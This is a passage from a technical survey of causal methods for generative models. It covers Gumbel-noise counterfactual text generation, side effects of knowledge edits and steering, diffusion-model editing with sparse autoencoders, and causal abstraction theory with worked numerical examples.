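The altered model then generates its own text with the recovered noise. At each position, it adds that position's noise to its logits and appends the token with the largest sum. If its text diverges from the original, its later logits depend on the new wording, but each position still uses the noise recovered for that position in the original. Past the end of the original text, it uses fresh noise. With no intervention, the procedure reproduces the original text exactly.

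### A worked example

Suppose three tokens have probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and an intervention changes them to (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). The noise stays the same, so each token's score changes by the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. The ratios are 0.4 for the first token, 1.67 for the second and 1.5 for the third.

If the original text contained the second token, that token had the highest score. Its score now rises by more than any other, so it is still the highest, and the token is certain to stay.

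If the original text contained the first token, the token chosen after the intervention depends on how far the first token's original score exceeded the others. For example, with noise (0.3, 0.1, −0.5), the original scores are −0.39, −1.10 and −2.11, so the first token is chosen. After the intervention, the scores are −1.31, −0.59 and −1.70, so the second token is chosen. If the first token's noise had been 1.5, it would have been chosen both times.

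The intervention cannot change any other token into the first one, because any token that was ahead of the first before the intervention is even further ahead afterwards. The first token therefore appears after the intervention only in cases where it also appeared before. It appears in 50% of all cases before the intervention and 20% after, so the overall probability that it stays is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Fresh sampling would produce it with probability 0.2, whatever the original token was.

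The third token wins both races if *E*₁ is more than 2.5 times *E*₃ and *E*₂ is more than 1.67 times *E*₃. Each multiplier is the larger of the two relevant probability ratios. The probability of this is 1/(1 + 2.5 + 1.67) ≈ 0.194. Dividing by the token's original probability of 0.2 gives about 0.97.

Overall, the token stays the same in 69% of cases, compared with 31% for two independent draws. The maximum possible is 70%, because the first token's probability falls by 0.3 and another token must take its place.

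### What edits and steering do to unrelated text

Ravfogel and colleagues applied hindsight sampling to two language models, GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b, with three kinds of intervention:

- Knowledge editing with MEMIT, which changes a few of the weights to replace a fact. One edit to GPT2-XL moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome, and another moved the koalas' habitat from Australia to New Zealand.
- Steering, which changes activations while the model runs. One version shifts the outputs of LLaMA3's attention layers to make its answers more truthful. The other, applied to both models, transforms the activations at layer 16 so that those for biographies of men have the same mean and covariance as those for biographies of women.
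- Instruction tuning, for which they compared LLaMA3-8b with the version that its developers had trained further to follow instructions.

For each pair of models, they took the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences and let the original model continue for up to 25 tokens. Few of these continuations involve museums, koalas or gender, so a precise intervention should leave most of them unchanged. They measured the change by normalized edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, relative to the text's length.

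MEMIT was the most precise, with a distance of 10–15%. In a random sample of five texts from the koala edit, four were unchanged. The fifth described a species native to "south-eastern Mexico" and northern Central America, which the edited model changed to Switzerland and Italy. This may be related to the koala edit, which also concerned an animal's habitat, but it is only one example. The other interventions changed more. Gender steering turned an assistant professor in a department of education into one in microbiology and immunology, and instruction tuning turned an Egyptian weightlifter into a squash player.

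Edit distance makes small effects look large because changing one token alters the input for every later token. Suppose an intervention has only a 1% chance of changing any given token, and every token after the first change also differs. Then 22% of 25-token texts contain a change, and on average 12% of all tokens differ. The distances for MEMIT are therefore compatible with a very small effect at each position.

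Ravfogel and colleagues also tested the Louvre edit on 75 texts that mentioned both the Louvre and Paris. The edited model put the museum in Rome in 54.6% of them and left it in Paris in the rest. The edit also changed other details. In one text that moved the museum to Rome, its founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian and its founding date from 1308 to 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues count such changes against the edit, but allow that some may come from associations the model already had. A pope is a plausible founder for a museum in Rome, so it is unclear whether an ideal edit would have kept le Gendre.

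### Changing a word instead of the network

Chatzi and colleagues change a token the model has already generated, without altering the network. In one story by Llama 3 8B-Instruct, they renamed Captain Lyra as Captain Maeve and regenerated everything after the first sentence with the same sampling noise. The next sentence was unchanged, but the ending differed. Lyra loses everything, while Maeve is reunited with a lost love. With fresh noise, the story diverged from the original after a few tokens.

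They then tested this on answers to 2,000 questions, replacing one token in the first half of each answer and, separately, one in the second half. For both Llama and Ministral-8B-Instruct, the regenerated text was closer to the original when they reused the original noise than when they used fresh noise.

The same method can reveal differences that don't appear in averages. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama generate fictional census records, 114 of which were usable. Median income was identical for men and women. But when they changed a man's record to a woman's and regenerated it with the same noise, income usually stayed the same or fell. When they changed a woman's record to a man's, it usually stayed the same or rose.

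Later work has extended the approach. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) replays recorded noise to generate alternative versions of student writing. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) applies the approach to an agent that acts in an environment and then reports back, with separate noise for the actions and the report.

### Why Gumbel noise?

Programs can also sample a token by dividing the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one per token, with lengths equal to the probabilities. A single uniform random number then selects the segment it falls in. This method, inverse transform sampling, gives exactly the same output probabilities as Gumbel noise, but its counterfactuals depend on the order of the segments. For the worked example, the probability that the original token stays is:

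| Original token | Fresh draw | Gumbel noise | Segments in order 1, 2, 3 | Segments in order 1, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Second | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.97 | 1 | 0 |

Every column gives the same overall probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 after the intervention, so no amount of output from the two models can show which column is right.

With the segments in order 1, 2, 3, the third token sometimes replaces the second, even though the second token's probability grew by a larger factor. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, find such results unintuitive and propose a condition that excludes them, called counterfactual stability. Under this condition, if token *i* was observed, the counterfactual can be another token *j* only if the intervention multiplies the probability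 of *j* by a larger factor than that of *i*. They introduced the condition to study what would have happened to patients under a different treatment policy, and proved that Gumbel noise satisfies it.

In the worked example, the figures 0.4 and 1 follow from stability alone, but 0.97 does not. For this intervention, the order 1, 3, 2 also satisfies stability, and under that order the third token never stays, even though its probability rose by half.

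Ravfogel and colleagues also draw an argument for Gumbel noise from the psychology of choice. In a model that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, each option has a fixed value plus independent noise from a common distribution, and people choose the option with the highest total. With three or more options, the choices follow the softmax formula only if the noise is Gumbel. This gives no reason to think that a language model's sampler works by adding independent noise to fixed values and picking the highest total. Ravfogel and colleagues appeal mainly to precedent and simplicity.

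Chatzi and colleagues note that Gumbel noise also no longer guarantees stability when a program draws only from the *k* most probable tokens, or from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, as many programs do. Suppose only the top two tokens are allowed and the probabilities change from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.29, 0.31). The second token drops out, and the first can replace it even though its probability fell by a larger proportion. In their experiments, reusing the noise still kept texts closer to the original under these settings.

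In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) objects to using Gumbel noise to generate counterfactuals. Gumbel noise doesn't describe the sampler that a given program actually runs, nor does it describe an ideal random draw, which has no noise to reuse. Beckers prefers to treat the draw as truly random, so one can find out what a model might have answered to a different prompt by giving it that prompt.

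In one of Beckers's examples, a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000 with equal probability, whatever the prompt, and it has just answered 1. Under counterfactual stability, it would certainly have answered 1 to any other prompt, while under Beckers's account the chance is one in a thousand. Another example shows that Gumbel noise adds assumptions beyond stability. If the second token was observed under probabilities (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and the counterfactual probabilities are (0.4, 0, 0.6), Gumbel noise gives the first and third tokens probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65. Plain resampling gives 0.4 and 0.6, which also satisfies stability.

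Beckers covers only changes to the prompt and leaves changes to the network's parameters for later work. The objection is still serious for hindsight sampling, where the Gumbel noise is an assumption about how the text was generated. It is weaker when the experimenter generates both texts with the same stored noise, since the comparison is then a fact about that program. Sharing noise also has a purely statistical benefit, and Beckers cites follow-up work in which it reduces the number of samples needed to compare language models.

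The findings on side effects probably don't depend much on the choice of noise. In the worked example, Gumbel noise preserves the original token almost as often as any construction could. If that holds more generally, other constructions would mostly produce more changes to unrelated text.

### Counterfactuals about meaning

In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) accept the use of noise but object to attaching it to tokens. In their example, an agent in a text adventure with numbered options meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the animal. Reusing the token noise makes "2" more likely with the lion, so this method predicts that an agent that just behaved cautiously will behave bravely.

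Pona and colleagues propose to describe each action by a label for its meaning, such as "cautious", and to reason about the label instead of the action. The label can come from human annotations, a trained classifier or another language model. The method infers the noise behind the observed label, uses that noise to find the distribution of labels in the new situation, and then favours actions that fit those labels. It needs only samples from the model, not its logits. They also prove that averaging the results over the noise gives the altered model's ordinary output distribution.

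They tested the method on 250 biographies under gender steering, and on Reddit comments after replacing the last token of the prompt. The labels were professions and emotions. The table shows how often the most probable label after the intervention differed from the original one:

| Test | Abstract method | Token noise |
|---|---|---|
| Professions, GPT2-XL | 4% | 40% |
| Emotions, GPT2-XL | 2% | 32% |
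| Emotions, Llama-3.2-1B | 5% | 37% |

These figures are for labels from trained classifiers. The gap was smaller when the labels came from another language model. For emotions in Llama-3.2-1B, the rates were then 41% and 67%.

The comparison favours the abstract method because it scores the property that the method tries to preserve. Someone checking gender steering for side effects may want to detect changes of profession. To test whether steering causes such changes, they can draw many ordinary samples from both models and compare how often each profession appears, which requires no assumptions about noise.

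In the adventure games that Pona and colleagues use as a case study, each action in a scene has a fixed label, so the label has no noise of its own. Taken literally, their formulas therefore give the same answer as fresh sampling. But Pona and colleagues report that actions with the observed label become more likely, presumably because they attach noise to the overall distribution of labels.

### Where the noise enters a diffusion model

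At each step of a diffusion model, the same network receives the current noisy image, the step number and usually a prompt, and predicts the noise in the image. The program uses this prediction to compute a slightly cleaner image. *FLUID* (2025), a method for disguising faces in photographs, gives the update in a form that also shows where one can intervene. Without the intervention, it is

*x*ₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ · *P*ₜ + *D*ₜ + σₜ*z*ₜ

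Here *P*ₜ is the current estimate of the finished picture, *D*ₜ puts back part of the predicted noise, and *z*ₜ is fresh random noise with size σₜ. The number α rises from near 0 to near 1 as the picture becomes clearer.

The latent inputs are therefore the initial noise, the prompt, and every *z*ₜ for which σₜ is above zero. The popular DDIM sampler sets σₜ to zero at every step, which leaves only the initial noise and the prompt. Stable Diffusion and similar models work on a compressed version of the picture, which their developers call a "latent", but after the first step this is an internal variable rather than a latent input.

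DDIM also makes abduction easier, because one can run its steps approximately in reverse to find the initial noise behind a photograph. *FLUID* uses this method because inverting a GAN is much less accurate: a GAN's latent input has far fewer dimensions than the picture. If the sampler adds noise along the way, many combinations of noise lead to the same picture, so the experimenter has to store the noise or infer it, as with text.

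The network is usually a U-Net, which shrinks the image to a small grid and then expands it again. The network runs once per step, so a layer's activations are a different internal variable at each step, and 50 steps give 50 such variables per layer. Many programs run the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, as *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) notes. Researchers therefore have to specify which steps and which of the two runs an intervention applies to.

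### Editing pictures through the bottleneck

Researchers often edit pictures at the U-Net's bottleneck, the smallest grid in the middle of the network, because simple changes to its activations have recognizable effects. For example, *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) shows that adding a fixed difference vector to these activations can make a face smile.

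U-Nets have connections that carry information around the bottleneck, and the program also passes the current image to the next step. The bottleneck is therefore not a cut, and changing it leaves much of the original information in place, as with BigGAN.

Kwon and colleagues introduced the best-known method for such edits, Asyrp ("asymmetric reverse process"). According to *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023), Asyrp first inverts a real photograph to its initial noise with DDIM. It then regenerates the picture, changing the bottleneck activations during an early range of steps. The changed activations affect *P*ₜ, while *D*ₜ still uses the prediction from the unchanged ones.

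The asymmetry matters because a change in the predicted noise moves *P*ₜ and *D*ₜ in opposite directions. Take a DDIM step in which α goes from 0.50 to 0.52. If the network predicts one more unit of noise at some pixel, *P*ₜ, the estimate of the finished picture, falls by one unit there, which lowers that pixel in the next image by √0.52 ≈ 0.72. But *D*ₜ adds back √0.48 ≈ 0.69, so the net change is about −0.03. Changing *P*ₜ alone makes the effect of this step about 25 times larger. This fits the finding in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* that Asyrp amplifies edits but isn't essential to them.

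Asyrp uses the new value for one term and the old value for the other. The unmodified sampler cannot produce this combination from any bottleneck activations, so Asyrp is not an ordinary intervention on the bottleneck. The edited pictures, however good, don't show what the unmodified sampler would have done with the new activations.

### Interventions on sparse features

More recent studies look for smaller units inside the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to represent an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a long list, and to rebuild the vector from them. To intervene, researchers change a feature's value, rebuild the activations and let the diffusion model continue. The rebuilt activations never exactly match the originals, so the comparison picture should also come from a run through the autoencoder, with no features changed.

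*SAeUron* (2025) uses this to make Stable Diffusion unlearn concepts. It trains the autoencoder on activations from every denoising step, picks the features most specific to the unwanted concept, and multiplies their values by a negative number, leaving the other features unchanged. In a standard sparse autoencoder, features never take negative values in normal runs. The guarantee for modular groups covers only values from a group's own range, so it doesn't apply here.

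Other studies differ mainly in where they place the autoencoder. *CASL* (2026) trains one on the bottleneck activations of a face generator at one fixed step. This autoencoder has 32 times as many features as the bottleneck has channels. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) describes an earlier approach by Surkov and colleagues, who analyse only what each cross-attention block (a block that brings in the prompt) adds to the activations it receives. Intervening on this addition lets the block's input pass through unchanged.

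Training a separate autoencoder for each block or step makes it hard to follow a concept through image generation. In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) train one autoencoder for four attention blocks and all 50 steps of the image generator SDXL, with small added components that adjust for differences between blocks and steps. They find that concepts move during generation from the earliest block in the downsampling half of the U-Net to intermediate and later blocks. An intervention on one block might therefore work at some steps and fail at others. The tracing is observational, so it shows where a feature is active but not where it affects the picture.

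### Why the output range says little here

None of these editing procedures, as described, checks whether the edited picture stays in the model's output range. For many diffusion models, such a check would reveal little, because almost any picture is faithful in this strict sense. If the sampler adds Gaussian noise at the last step, any picture is possible. Even without added noise, the initial noise has as many dimensions as the image that the model works on. If the network is smooth enough, then in the limit of infinitely many small steps every image has its own initial noise, including images of pure static.

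It is more useful to ask how unusual the required noise is. The length of a vector of 65,536 independent standard normal numbers is almost always within 3 of 256. One could invert an edited picture with DDIM and check whether the length of the recovered noise is near 256. A length near 256 wouldn't prove that the picture is typical, but a length far from it would be a warning sign, provided that unedited pictures pass the same test.

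The same problem arises for text. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so a language model that samples from its full vocabulary can produce any text from any prompt. Every intervention is therefore faithful, even one that makes the model write nonsense. If the model samples only from the most probable tokens, some texts become impossible and faithfulness can fail. Ravfogel and colleagues measure how much a text changes, and Pona and colleagues measure whether its meaning stays the same. Neither group measures how probable the new text is under the original model, although anyone with access to the logits can compute this and compare it with the probability of ordinary samples.

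## What a simpler causal model of a network must satisfy

A simple procedure, such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third", is a causal model, as a network is, but with a few variables instead of thousands. Researchers can intervene on both and compare the results. Causal abstraction specifies how the results must agree for the procedure to describe the network accurately.

### Two maps that must agree

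The earlier example of adding three numbers can be written out as a small network:

- *h*₁ := 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂
- *h*₂ := *x*₃
- *y* := *h*₁/2 + *h*₂

The proposed high-level model computes *S* := *x*₁ + *x*₂ and returns *S* + *x*₃. Two maps connect it to the network. The state map τ turns a complete state of the network into a state of the high-level model by setting *S* to *h*₁/2, keeping the inputs and the output, and dropping *h*₂. The intervention map ω turns interventions on the network into interventions on the high-level model. For example, setting *h*₁ to 18 becomes setting *S* to 9.

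On the inputs 1, 3 and 5, setting *h*₁ to 18 makes the network return 14, and τ translates the resulting state into *S* = 9 with output 14. We can also translate the intervention first and run the high-level model with *S* set to 9, which gives 9 + 5 = 14. The two routes must lead to the same state for every intervention *i* that ω translates:

τ(network state under *i*) = high-level state under ω(*i*)

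In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues introduced this condition for models with random inputs, where both routes must give the same probability distribution. They call the relation an exact transformation. Whether it holds depends on which set of interventions is chosen.

Their main example replaces many variables with averages. Suppose *z*₁ := *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ and *z*₂ := 2*w*₁ + *w*₂. The coefficients of each *w* sum to 3, so the mean of the *z*s is always three times the mean of the *w*s, and a model containing only the two means correctly predicts the effect of setting both *w*s. But if only *w*₁ is set, the mean of the *w*s can still vary with *w*₂, and no hard intervention on the means has that effect.

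Total cholesterol fails this test. Researchers once treated it as a cause of heart disease, but diet experiments gave conflicting results. One type of cholesterol, LDL, raises the risk, while another, HDL, lowers it, so two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects on the risk. A model that contains only total cholesterol must predict the same effect for both diets.

Rubenstein and colleagues also place two requirements on ω. Every high-level intervention must be the translation of at least one low-level intervention, since otherwise the simpler model would include interventions that nobody can carry out. And if one low-level intervention extends another by setting additional variables, its translation must likewise extend the other's translation.

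The second requirement rules out some high-level models that match the distributions but are wrong about when someone has intervened. For example, let *X*₁ be random, let *X*₂ equal −*X*₁, and let the high-level model track their sum. The sum is always 0 if nobody intervenes, but it varies with *X*₁ if someone sets *X*₂ to 0. A high-level model in which the sum varies by itself can fit both cases if ω treats the undisturbed system as an intervention and the intervention on *X*₂ as no intervention.

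### How unrelated models can pass the test

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, show that exact transformation is still too permissive, and they add requirements one at a time.

Beckers and Halpern require the simpler model to be an exact transformation of the detailed one for every probability distribution over the exogenous variables. If one distribution were enough, unrelated models could qualify. Suppose no interventions are allowed and one setting of the exogenous variables has probability 1, so that each model is always in a single state. If τ sends everything to the other model's state, each model is an exact transformation of the other, even if one describes a thermostat and the other a chess program. When the set of allowed interventions is countable, Beckers and Halpern show that their requirement is equivalent to having a third map, from low-level to high-level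 exogenous values. With this map, applying τ to the low-level outcome gives the same state as running the high-level model, for each exogenous setting and each allowed intervention. For a generator, the simpler model must therefore be right for each latent input, not just on average.

The intervention map ω can also hide differences between models. In one model *X*₂ copies *X*₁, and in another the two variables are independent. If we may only set *X*₁ in the first model, and may only set both variables to the same value in the second, then both variables end up at the chosen value in either model. Each model therefore counts as a description of the other, although only the first has an arrow from *X*₁ to *X*₂. The match depends on ω mapping "set *X*₁ to 0" to "set both to 0", while τ leaves every state unchanged.

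To prevent this, Beckers and Halpern let τ determine ω. They take all the low-level states compatible with an intervention and translate each one with τ. If the resulting set is exactly the set of states compatible with some high-level intervention, ω maps the low-level intervention to that one. Otherwise the low-level intervention has no translation. They also require τ to reach every high-level state. Without this requirement, the high-level model could include a switch that is on in every translated state, and the model could behave arbitrarily when the switch is off. Together these conditions define what they call a τ-abstraction.

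A strong τ-abstraction must also provide a counterpart for every high-level intervention, and the two routes must agree for every low-level intervention that has a translation. Both requirements can fail in natural cases. In a two-by-two grid of pixels, let one variable count the black pixels in the top row and another count those in the left column. The counts can't be set independently because they share a pixel, so if the first is 2, the second is at least 1. The need for independence resembles the product condition for modular groups, but it applies to the high-level variables and to all possible settings of the pixels.

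The other failure involves an object's speed, height and mass, with kinetic and potential energy as the high-level variables. Setting only the mass leaves every pair of energies possible for a suitable speed and height, so under the rule, this intervention corresponds to doing nothing. But doubling the mass of a moving object doubles its kinetic energy. The two energies are still a τ-abstraction if we only allow interventions that set speed, height and mass together.

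In a constructive abstraction, the strictest notion, each high-level variable also depends only on its own set of low-level variables, and these sets do not overlap. Some low-level variables may belong to no set and have no counterpart in the high-level model. Beckers and Halpern expect this notion to be the most useful in practice.

They count the averages example as constructive, but by their rule it fails in the same way as the energies. If the variables can take any real value, every mean is still possible after *w*₁ is set to 0, so the rule translates this intervention as "do nothing", even though it usually changes the mean. Geiger and colleagues avoid this in the published version of their theory by translating only interventions that set all the low-level variables corresponding to a high-level variable.

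### Does every high-level variable have its own neurons?

Beckers and Halpern conjecture that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps under a few minor technical conditions. Wentworth doubts this in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, a blog post about their paper. The post's first counterexample, which described colliding particles as a fluid, turned out not to be a τ-abstraction. The second is a system that scrambles the order of its variables. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) also presents examples that it describes as strong but not constructive.

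In a small version of the scrambling example, two wires carry two binary signals. When a switch is at 0, wire 1 carries the first signal and wire 2 the second, and when it is at 1, they are swapped. The high-level model has one variable for each signal. To set the first signal, we fix the switch and then set whichever wire carries that signal, which leaves the second signal unchanged. Moving only the switch changes neither signal. Setting one wire without fixing the switch does not translate into a high-level intervention, because it is unclear which signal it affects. All the interventions that do translate give matching results in the two models, so this is a strong abstraction. But both high-level variables depend on the switch and both wires, so they cannot have separate sets of low-level variables. The conjecture is therefore false unless its technical conditions exclude such cases.

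Neural networks have a similar problem even without a switch, because one group of neurons can carry several quantities at once. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which two neurons encode two bits, *x*₁ and *x*₂, rotated by 20 degrees:

- *y*₁ := 0.94*x*₁ + 0.34*x*₂
- *y*₂ := −0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

The last step undoes the rotation and returns 1 only if the recovered bits add up to 2, so the network computes "*x*₁ and *x*₂". Suppose the input is (0, 1) and we want to replace the first bit with the one from (1, 1), which should change the output to 1. Neither neuron corresponds to either bit, so copying *y*₁ from the second input doesn't do this. The recovered values are then about 0.88 and 1.32, which add up to 2.20, so the network returns 0.

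Geiger and colleagues solve this by translating the network's state with an invertible function before looking for high-level variables. In this example the function rotates the two activations back by 20 degrees. Each new coordinate is then one bit, and one can intervene on it as follows:

1. Compute the activations that the original mechanisms would produce.
2. Translate them into the new coordinates.
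3. Overwrite the chosen coordinate.
4. Translate the result back into activations.

The procedure above uses the neurons' old mechanisms to construct new ones. A hard intervention on the neurons would discard the old mechanisms, including what they contribute to the second bit. Geiger and colleagues call any rule that maps old mechanisms to new ones an interventional. Hard and soft interventions are special cases in which the new mechanisms don't depend on the old ones.

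This definition covers every way of turning one model into another with the same variables. It even includes an interventional that reverses a binary variable's mechanism, so that applying it twice restores the original. Hard interventions can't undo themselves like this. If two of them set different variables, their order doesn't matter, and if they set the same variable, the later one replaces the earlier one. Geiger and colleagues therefore look for classes of interventionals with these two properties, which they call intervention algebras, and treat each class as hard interventions on a new set of variables. For example, setting individual digits of a number has both properties. Changing the tens digit of 472 to 3 and the units digit to 9 gives 439 in either order, and changing the tens digit to 3 and then to 5 gives 452.

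Translating a network with an invertible function provably always gives an exact transformation of it, so the translation alone doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. That depends on whether the new coordinates behave like the variables of the high-level model. Distributed alignment search looks for such coordinates by training a rotation. Allowing more complicated translations makes a match less informative, because without restrictions, almost any high-level model can be made to fit.

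### Three steps from a network to a simpler model

In Geiger and colleagues' definition, an alignment assigns each high-level variable its own set of low-level variables or translated coordinates, and a function that maps the set's values to values of the high-level variable. The function may be undefined for some values, which helps when only some activations have a clear meaning. If the alignment gives an exact transformation, the high-level model is a constructive abstraction.

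Any alignment is a combination of three operations:

- Marginalization removes variables and connects their parents directly to their children.
- Variable merge combines several variables into one, whose value is the list of their values.
- Value merge treats different values of a variable as the same.

Value merge has a counterpart in the philosophy of causation. In an example from Stephen Yablo, a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that a target's crimson color caused the bird to peck is misleading, because the bird would also have pecked at a scarlet target. Merging the shades into "red" and "not red" gives a better explanation.

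Merging can also remove differences that matter. An earlier version of the theory by Geiger and colleagues includes an example in which *X* is 0 or 1 and *Y* := *X* + 2. If we merge the two values of *X*, the merged value no longer determines whether *Y* is 2 or 3. We can always write down an alignment, but whether it gives an abstraction depends on the mechanisms.

### A network that finds the larger of two numbers

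Geiger and colleagues illustrate the three operations with a network that takes two positive numbers and returns the larger:

- *y*₁ := max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)
- *y*₂ := max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)
- *y*₃ := max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)
- *z* := ½(*y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃)

For the input (5, 1), the three activations are 4, 0 and 6, and the output is 5.

Marginalizing *y*₃ gives *z* := ½(*y*₁ + *y*₂ + *x*₁ + *x*₂). A variable merge then combines *y*₁ and *y*₂ into a pair. Both steps are sound. The last step merges the pair's values into two values, 1 if *x*₁ is larger and 0 otherwise. The resulting model compares the two numbers and selects *x*₁ or *x*₂.

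The rule for the last step has a small misprint. It assigns 1 when *y*₁ ≥ 0, which is always true because *y*₁ is never negative. The condition should be *y*₁ > 0.

Even with this correction, the final model is not a constructive abstraction of the network, although Geiger and colleagues present it as one. If we run the network on (5, 1) but set *y*₁ and *y*₂ to their values on (4, 1), which are 3 and 0, the network returns ½(3 + 0 + 6) = 4.5. In the high-level model, the comparison is 1 for both inputs, so copying it changes nothing and the model predicts 5. Copying from (1, 4) instead gives a larger error, because the network again returns 4.5 but the model selects the second number and predicts 1.

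The first failure occurs even though the intervention stays within the joint internal range. After the intervention, the three activations are 3, 0 and 6, the same values the network computes in a normal run on (4.5, 1.5), for which the right answer is 4.5. Unusual activations therefore don't explain why the high-level model gets the intervention's effect wrong.

The network adds the absolute difference between its two inputs to their sum and halves the result, without ever selecting one of the inputs. An accurate high-level model merges *y*₁ and *y*₂ into one variable, *D* := *y*₁ + *y*₂, which equals the absolute difference between *x*₁ and *x*₂ in normal runs. The model's output is then ½(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *D*), which matches the network's output however we set *y*₁ and *y*₂.

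Both high-level models return the larger of any two inputs, so only an intervention can show that the network responds to the size of the difference between the inputs as well as its sign.

### Measuring how far a model is from exact

A trained network will rarely match a simple model exactly, so Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction. It requires three choices:

- a distance between high-level states, to measure the disagreement between the two routes;
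- a probability distribution over interventions;
- a statistic, such as the mean, to summarize the distances in one number.

The compare-and-select model shows how much these choices matter. Let all inputs be whole numbers from 1 to 10, and let each intervention copy *y*₁ and *y*₂ from a source input into a run on a base input. The distance is the difference between the output of the network and that of the high-level model. For three ways of choosing the inputs, with all allowed combinations equally likely, the results are:

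| Base and source inputs | Mean distance | Largest distance | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source is the same as the base | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| The same number is larger in both, with no ties | 1.2 | 4 | 14% |
| Independent | 2.3 | 9 | 6.7% |

In the first row, the interventions change nothing, so the score measures only ordinary behaviour. In the last row, the two models match only when *x*₁ − *x*₂ is the same in the base and the source. The high-level model is the same in every row, so a single score means little without a description of the interventions used.

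*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) uses the largest distance over all interventions, which avoids choosing a distribution over them. This is strict, because one bizarre intervention can determine the result. A reader of Wentworth's post gives the example of describing the air in a room by its temperature, which does not have to cover freezing half the room and burning the other half so that the average stays the same. Choosing a distribution lets us give such cases little weight, but an unusual intervention may also be the one that reveals the mistake, as it can in the network for the larger number.

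### Building the simpler model from data

So far, both models have been known, and the question was whether they match. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) aims to learn a high-level model from data when the low-level mechanisms are unknown. It uses the same kinds of merging. In a study of restaurant food, for example, it combines carbohydrates, fat and protein into the single variable "calories", computed as 4*C* + 9*F* + 4*P* from their weights in grams. Five grams of carbohydrate count the same as five grams of protein, since both provide 20 calories.

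The high-level model is a generative model called a neural causal model. Each variable has its own small neural network, which computes it from its parents in the causal graph and random noise. Variables with a hidden common cause share some of their noise. The user supplies the graph, and training adjusts the networks until the model reproduces the available data, translated into high-level variables. The user can then intervene directly on a variable such as calories, without first finding it among the activations of a trained generator.

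A simpler model can match all the observed data and still mispredict the effect of an intervention, as Xia and Bareinboim show with an invented drug trial. The drug has two doses, and it helps only wealthy patients, who are also more likely to take both. A high-level model merges the doses into "fully treated" or not and ignores wealth. Among people who took both doses, 85% recover, and the model reproduces this figure along with all the other observed frequencies. But it also predicts that 85% would recover if everyone had to take both doses, when the true figure is 50%. The model fails because it has no hidden common cause of treatment and recovery. With one, it could get both figures right, even with the doses merged, since incomplete treatment has the same effect whichever dose is missing.

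Xia and Bareinboim define consistency separately for observations, interventions and counterfactuals, because a model can be accurate for one and wrong for another. A model that is consistent for all three is a constructive abstraction.

Merging values is safe only under a condition that *Learning Invariances for Causal Abstraction Inference* (Kroeger, Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) calls the abstract invariance condition. If any two low-level states translate to the same high-level state, applying the mechanisms to each with the same noise must give results that also translate to the same high-level values. Total cholesterol violates this condition, and so does the compare-and-select model. In that model, with the inputs fixed at (5, 1), the pairs (4, 0) and (3, 0) both translate to 1 but lead to the outputs 5 and 4.5.

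We can check the condition in a network whose weights we have, but when the mechanisms are unknown, the only way to guarantee it is to merge no values. Kroeger and colleagues explain why using an image of an animal and a rotated copy of it. Merging the two is safe if the variable they affect is whether the animal is a cat or a dog, but it removes the relevant information if that variable is whether the animal is lying on its side. Xia and Bareinboim deal with this by using an autoencoder to learn a one-to-one representation, which, however, cannot discard irrelevant detail.

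Kroeger and colleagues allow smaller representations when the user knows that certain changes have no effect on any variable that depends directly on the merged ones. They merge two values if a chain of such changes connects them. For example, an election with three districts and two candidates has eight possible results, but only four values remain if all that matters is how many districts each candidate won. For images, they train an encoder with contrastive learning, which gives an image and its altered copies similar representations. The method satisfies the condition only if the user is right about which changes have no effect.

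Another paper by Xia and Bareinboim, which Kroeger and colleagues describe briefly, allows violations of the condition and treats high-level interventions as soft interventions on the low-level model. In the cholesterol example, setting the total to 200 would leave LDL and HDL free to vary as long as they add up to 200. The effect on heart disease would then depend on how the intervention divides the total between them. The user has to make additional assumptions about that division, and even then the data determine the answers to fewer causal questions.

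## Testing a causal model by swapping activations between inputs

To check a high-level model against a network, a researcher has to choose which activation values to insert. Arbitrary values are a poor choice, because an activation of 3.7 has no clear meaning if the network never produces it. Copying values from the network's run on another input avoids this problem.

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. The experimenter runs the network on the source, stores the values of some internal variables, and then runs the network on the base with those variables fixed at the stored values. The same operation on the high-level model gives a predicted output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the prediction. If the high-level model has several variables, each can take its value from a different source.

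Swapping activations between inputs also determines which high-level value a set of activations represents. In the definition Geiger and colleagues use, this is the value the high-level variable has on the input that produced the activations. If two inputs produce the same activations but different high-level values, the definition fails and the proposed alignment is wrong. Activations that no input produces have no assigned value, so the test never inserts them.

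### Comparing two pairs of shapes

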